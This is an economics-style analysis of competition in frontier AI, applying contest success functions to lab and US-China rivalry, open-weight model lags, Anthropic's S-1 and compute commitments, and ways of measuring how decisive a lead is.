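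Anthropic seems to regard the commercial contest and the race to automate research as closely linked. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the company's filing to sell shares to the public (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and the company claims that its business will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. If that is right, a modest lead in research could eventually decide a market that small leads do not decide today.

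Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and contrasts them with customers who can leave at any time. Much of the cost is therefore sunk, which could push a weak developer out of the race. But a developer that loses the race does not lose all the value of its compute, because it can still use it to serve customers or try to resell it.

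### Advantage between states

In its paper, Anthropic rejects the word "race" for competition between the United States and China because there may be no finish line. It describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front, but says China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply around the world. This seems to describe a contest for shares, in which a country can lose on one front and gain on another.

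Other parts of the argument imply much higher decisiveness. Anthropic says that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that AI will speed up this cycle as it does more of the research. The paper cites an estimate that, with stricter controls on chip exports, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In a lottery contest based on compute, this advantage would give the United States a 92% chance of winning. If research speeds up only with the square root of compute, the chance is 77%.

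Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and wants to extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. It wants this partly for safety, because it expects close competition to pressure companies to release models without enough testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the Chinese labs whose access to chips it wants to restrict.

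Whether a longer lead would make the race safer depends on the contest success function. In the worked race, a gap in capability removed a third of the risk under the all-pay rule but hardly any in the lottery contest. The proposed policies could also change decisiveness. Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close partly through distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. Blocking distillation would widen the gap but also make it harder for a laggard to catch up, so each further lead would matter more.

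In the logistic race with m = 5 and enmity at 0.9, a policy that widens the capability gap from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the risk from 50% to 35%. If it also doubles m to 10, the risk falls only to 45%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the size of the lead is not enough to judge such a policy.

### Runaway leads and fast followers

The strongest argument for something close to the all-pay rule is that a lead in AI might compound, because a lab with better models can use them to do better research while its rivals fall further behind. Some advocates of racing expect this to end in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Anthropic makes a more limited argument. It expects a lead in AI to speed up work on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and says that a government could deploy a new military capability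 within weeks.

The main objection is that competitors imitate advances quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which advocates open software, argues that the gap resets with every release cycle. If every advance reaches competitors a few months later, no lab can turn one success into a permanent lead.

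Defenders of the frontier labs' position reply that followers are always copying older models. The newsletter Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, leaving open models in "perpetual catch-up". A customer with an easy task can choose the cheapest model that does it, but a customer with a very hard task may have only one choice. The market as a whole then looks shared, even though the leader wins all the customers with the hardest tasks.

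Imitation might also become harder. Rivals can learn from a model's outputs only if they have access to it, and a lab could use its best model for research long before releasing it. Anthropic says Chinese labs are also starting to keep their best models private.

Suppose one lab starts with a three-month lead, which AI-assisted research widens and imitation narrows. After a year, the labs compete in a logistic contest with Gan's decisiveness parameter of 0.075 per month. The leader's chance of winning then depends on the balance between these two forces.

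| Net change in the lead per month | Lead after a year | Odds in favour of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 1.6 months | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0% | 3.0 months | 1.25 to 1 |
| +5% | 5.4 months | 1.5 to 1 |
| +20% | 27 months | 7.4 to 1 |

In the last row, each month of the original lead affects the odds about nine times as much as it would without growth. With faster growth or a longer race, the result approaches the all-pay rule. Nobody has measured this net rate for leading labs, and the public lags come from a period when AI has done only part of the research.

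Noisy research is another reason for doubt. A lab that is ahead might back the wrong approach, or a rival might have a better idea. Compounding can amplify such luck as well as overcome it, because a lagging lab that makes a breakthrough early enough gains a lead that then grows. The contest may therefore be very decisive once one lab has pulled ahead, even though the winner is hard to predict at the start.

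Critics of racing also doubt that the first country to build advanced AI could completely dominate the others, and argue that cooperation or deterrence could bring most of the benefits at much less risk. Advocates reply that the survival of free societies could be at stake. The two sides disagree mainly about how much winning is worth. A lead could decide who wins but leave the loser secure, and even a small chance of winning could be worth a great deal.

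A smaller prize reduces risk much more under some functions than others. In the worked logistic race with m = 10, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the risk from 78% to 33%, but under the all-pay rule, two equal developers take no precautions at either level. Persuading governments that defeat would be bearable could therefore help a lot if luck plays some part in the contest, but very little if equally matched rivals believe that the slightest lead will decide it.

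### Measuring decisiveness

Even the size of a lead is hard to measure. Raschka finds that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was 71 days behind the closed frontier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares models on an average of four benchmarks and concludes that no open model matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, until December, about seven months later.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than Epoch AI does in general capability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may find it easier to tune their models to tests they can see.

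These differences directly affect the estimate of decisiveness. The next table gives the logistic decisiveness that each measure of the lag would imply if a leader earned exactly twice as much as an open-weight follower. It uses the midpoint where the source gives a range.

| Measure of the lag | Months | Implied decisiveness per month | Odds after a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka, December 2026) | 3.1 | 0.23 | 15 to 1 |
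| General index (Epoch AI) | 4 | 0.17 | 8 to 1 |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6.5 | 0.11 | 3.6 to 1 |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 9 | 0.08 | 2.5 to 1 |

The lags are estimates, but the revenue ratio is an assumption. Even with perfect revenue data, an analyst could reach very different conclusions about how much a year's lead is worth. Price would be another problem, since open models may earn less simply because they are cheaper.

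Spending does not settle the matter either. In a ratio-form contest with sunk costs, each of n equal competitors spends

αV(n − 1)/n²

where α is the power and V is the prize. If three labs each spend $100 billion, αV must be $450 billion. The prize could be $900 billion with a power of 0.5, $450 billion with a power of 1, or $300 billion with a power of 1.5. Gan's calibration has the same weakness.

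The effect of compute on performance is a third unknown. If performance rises with the square root of compute, a ratio form with power 2 in performance is the same as a lottery contest in compute, so an analyst who sees only compute and sales cannot tell whether buyers respond strongly to modest improvements or weakly to large ones.

Events that change one factor at a time would help. For example, a delayed data centre might set back one lab's next model without changing what customers are willing to pay, and an analyst could then measure how much revenue moved to rivals. The switching that Egan and colleagues find around model releases is a promising start, but developers choose when to release and often change prices and add features at the same time, so a release does not isolate the effect of one factor.

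Analysts need data from several generations of models, measured on a scale with a meaningful zero, to tell whether the ratio form or the difference form fits better. Benchmark indexes are poorly suited to this because their zero is arbitrary. With a power of 20, a ratio form gives a model scoring 169 odds of 1.4 to 1 against one scoring 166. If the makers of the index had set its zero 100 points higher, the same models would score 69 and 66, and the odds would be 2.4 to 1. The logistic form would give the same odds on both scales because it depends only on the difference between the scores, but that isn't evidence that the market works this way.

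The length of tasks that a model can complete is a better scale. Mozilla estimates that the best closed models can handle software tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can, for example 12 hours instead of 6.9. If the leader has 64% of the revenue at those levels, a ratio form in task length implies that it also had 64% when it could do one-hour tasks and its rival could do 34-minute tasks. A logistic form in hours implies that it had only 51% then, because the gap was less than half an hour. Revenue data from both periods could distinguish the two forms if the analyst also accounted for prices and existing customers.

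Customers also differ, so no single curve may fit. OpenAI had the largest share of payments in the card data that Egan and colleagues studied. But among people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025, 24.7% had kept only Claude by June 2026 and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT, according to YipitData. The odds between the two products can therefore favor ChatGPT in one group of buyers and Claude in another.

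### Whether decisiveness rises as the race advances

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as developers learn which steps remain. Frontier AI partly supports this view. If bigger training runs bring predictable gains, the lab with more compute is less likely to lose through bad luck, and automated research could widen its lead. But automation might also let a lab try many more unusual ideas, which would make surprises more common.

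The public record shows no steady trend. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka's lags rise and fall from one release to the next. A longer lag would mean only that the leader was further ahead, not that decisiveness had risen.

Newcomers can still gain ground quickly in the customer market, as SpaceXAI did in October. CNAS considers it very uncertain how much of that market will go to cheap models that are good enough. If such models suffice for more tasks, a lead in capability could matter less to customers each year. At the same time, it could matter more inside the labs, where a better model speeds up the next round of research. Decisiveness would then fall in the customer market and rise in research, and a contest model with a single decisiveness parameter could not represent either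 change.

Outsiders could find it hard to see a rise inside the labs. Raschka notes that developers may reach a given score privately before any public model does. To detect a rise, outsiders would need to know how capable unreleased models are, how much they speed up research, and whether the labs that have them are increasing their lead over the rest.
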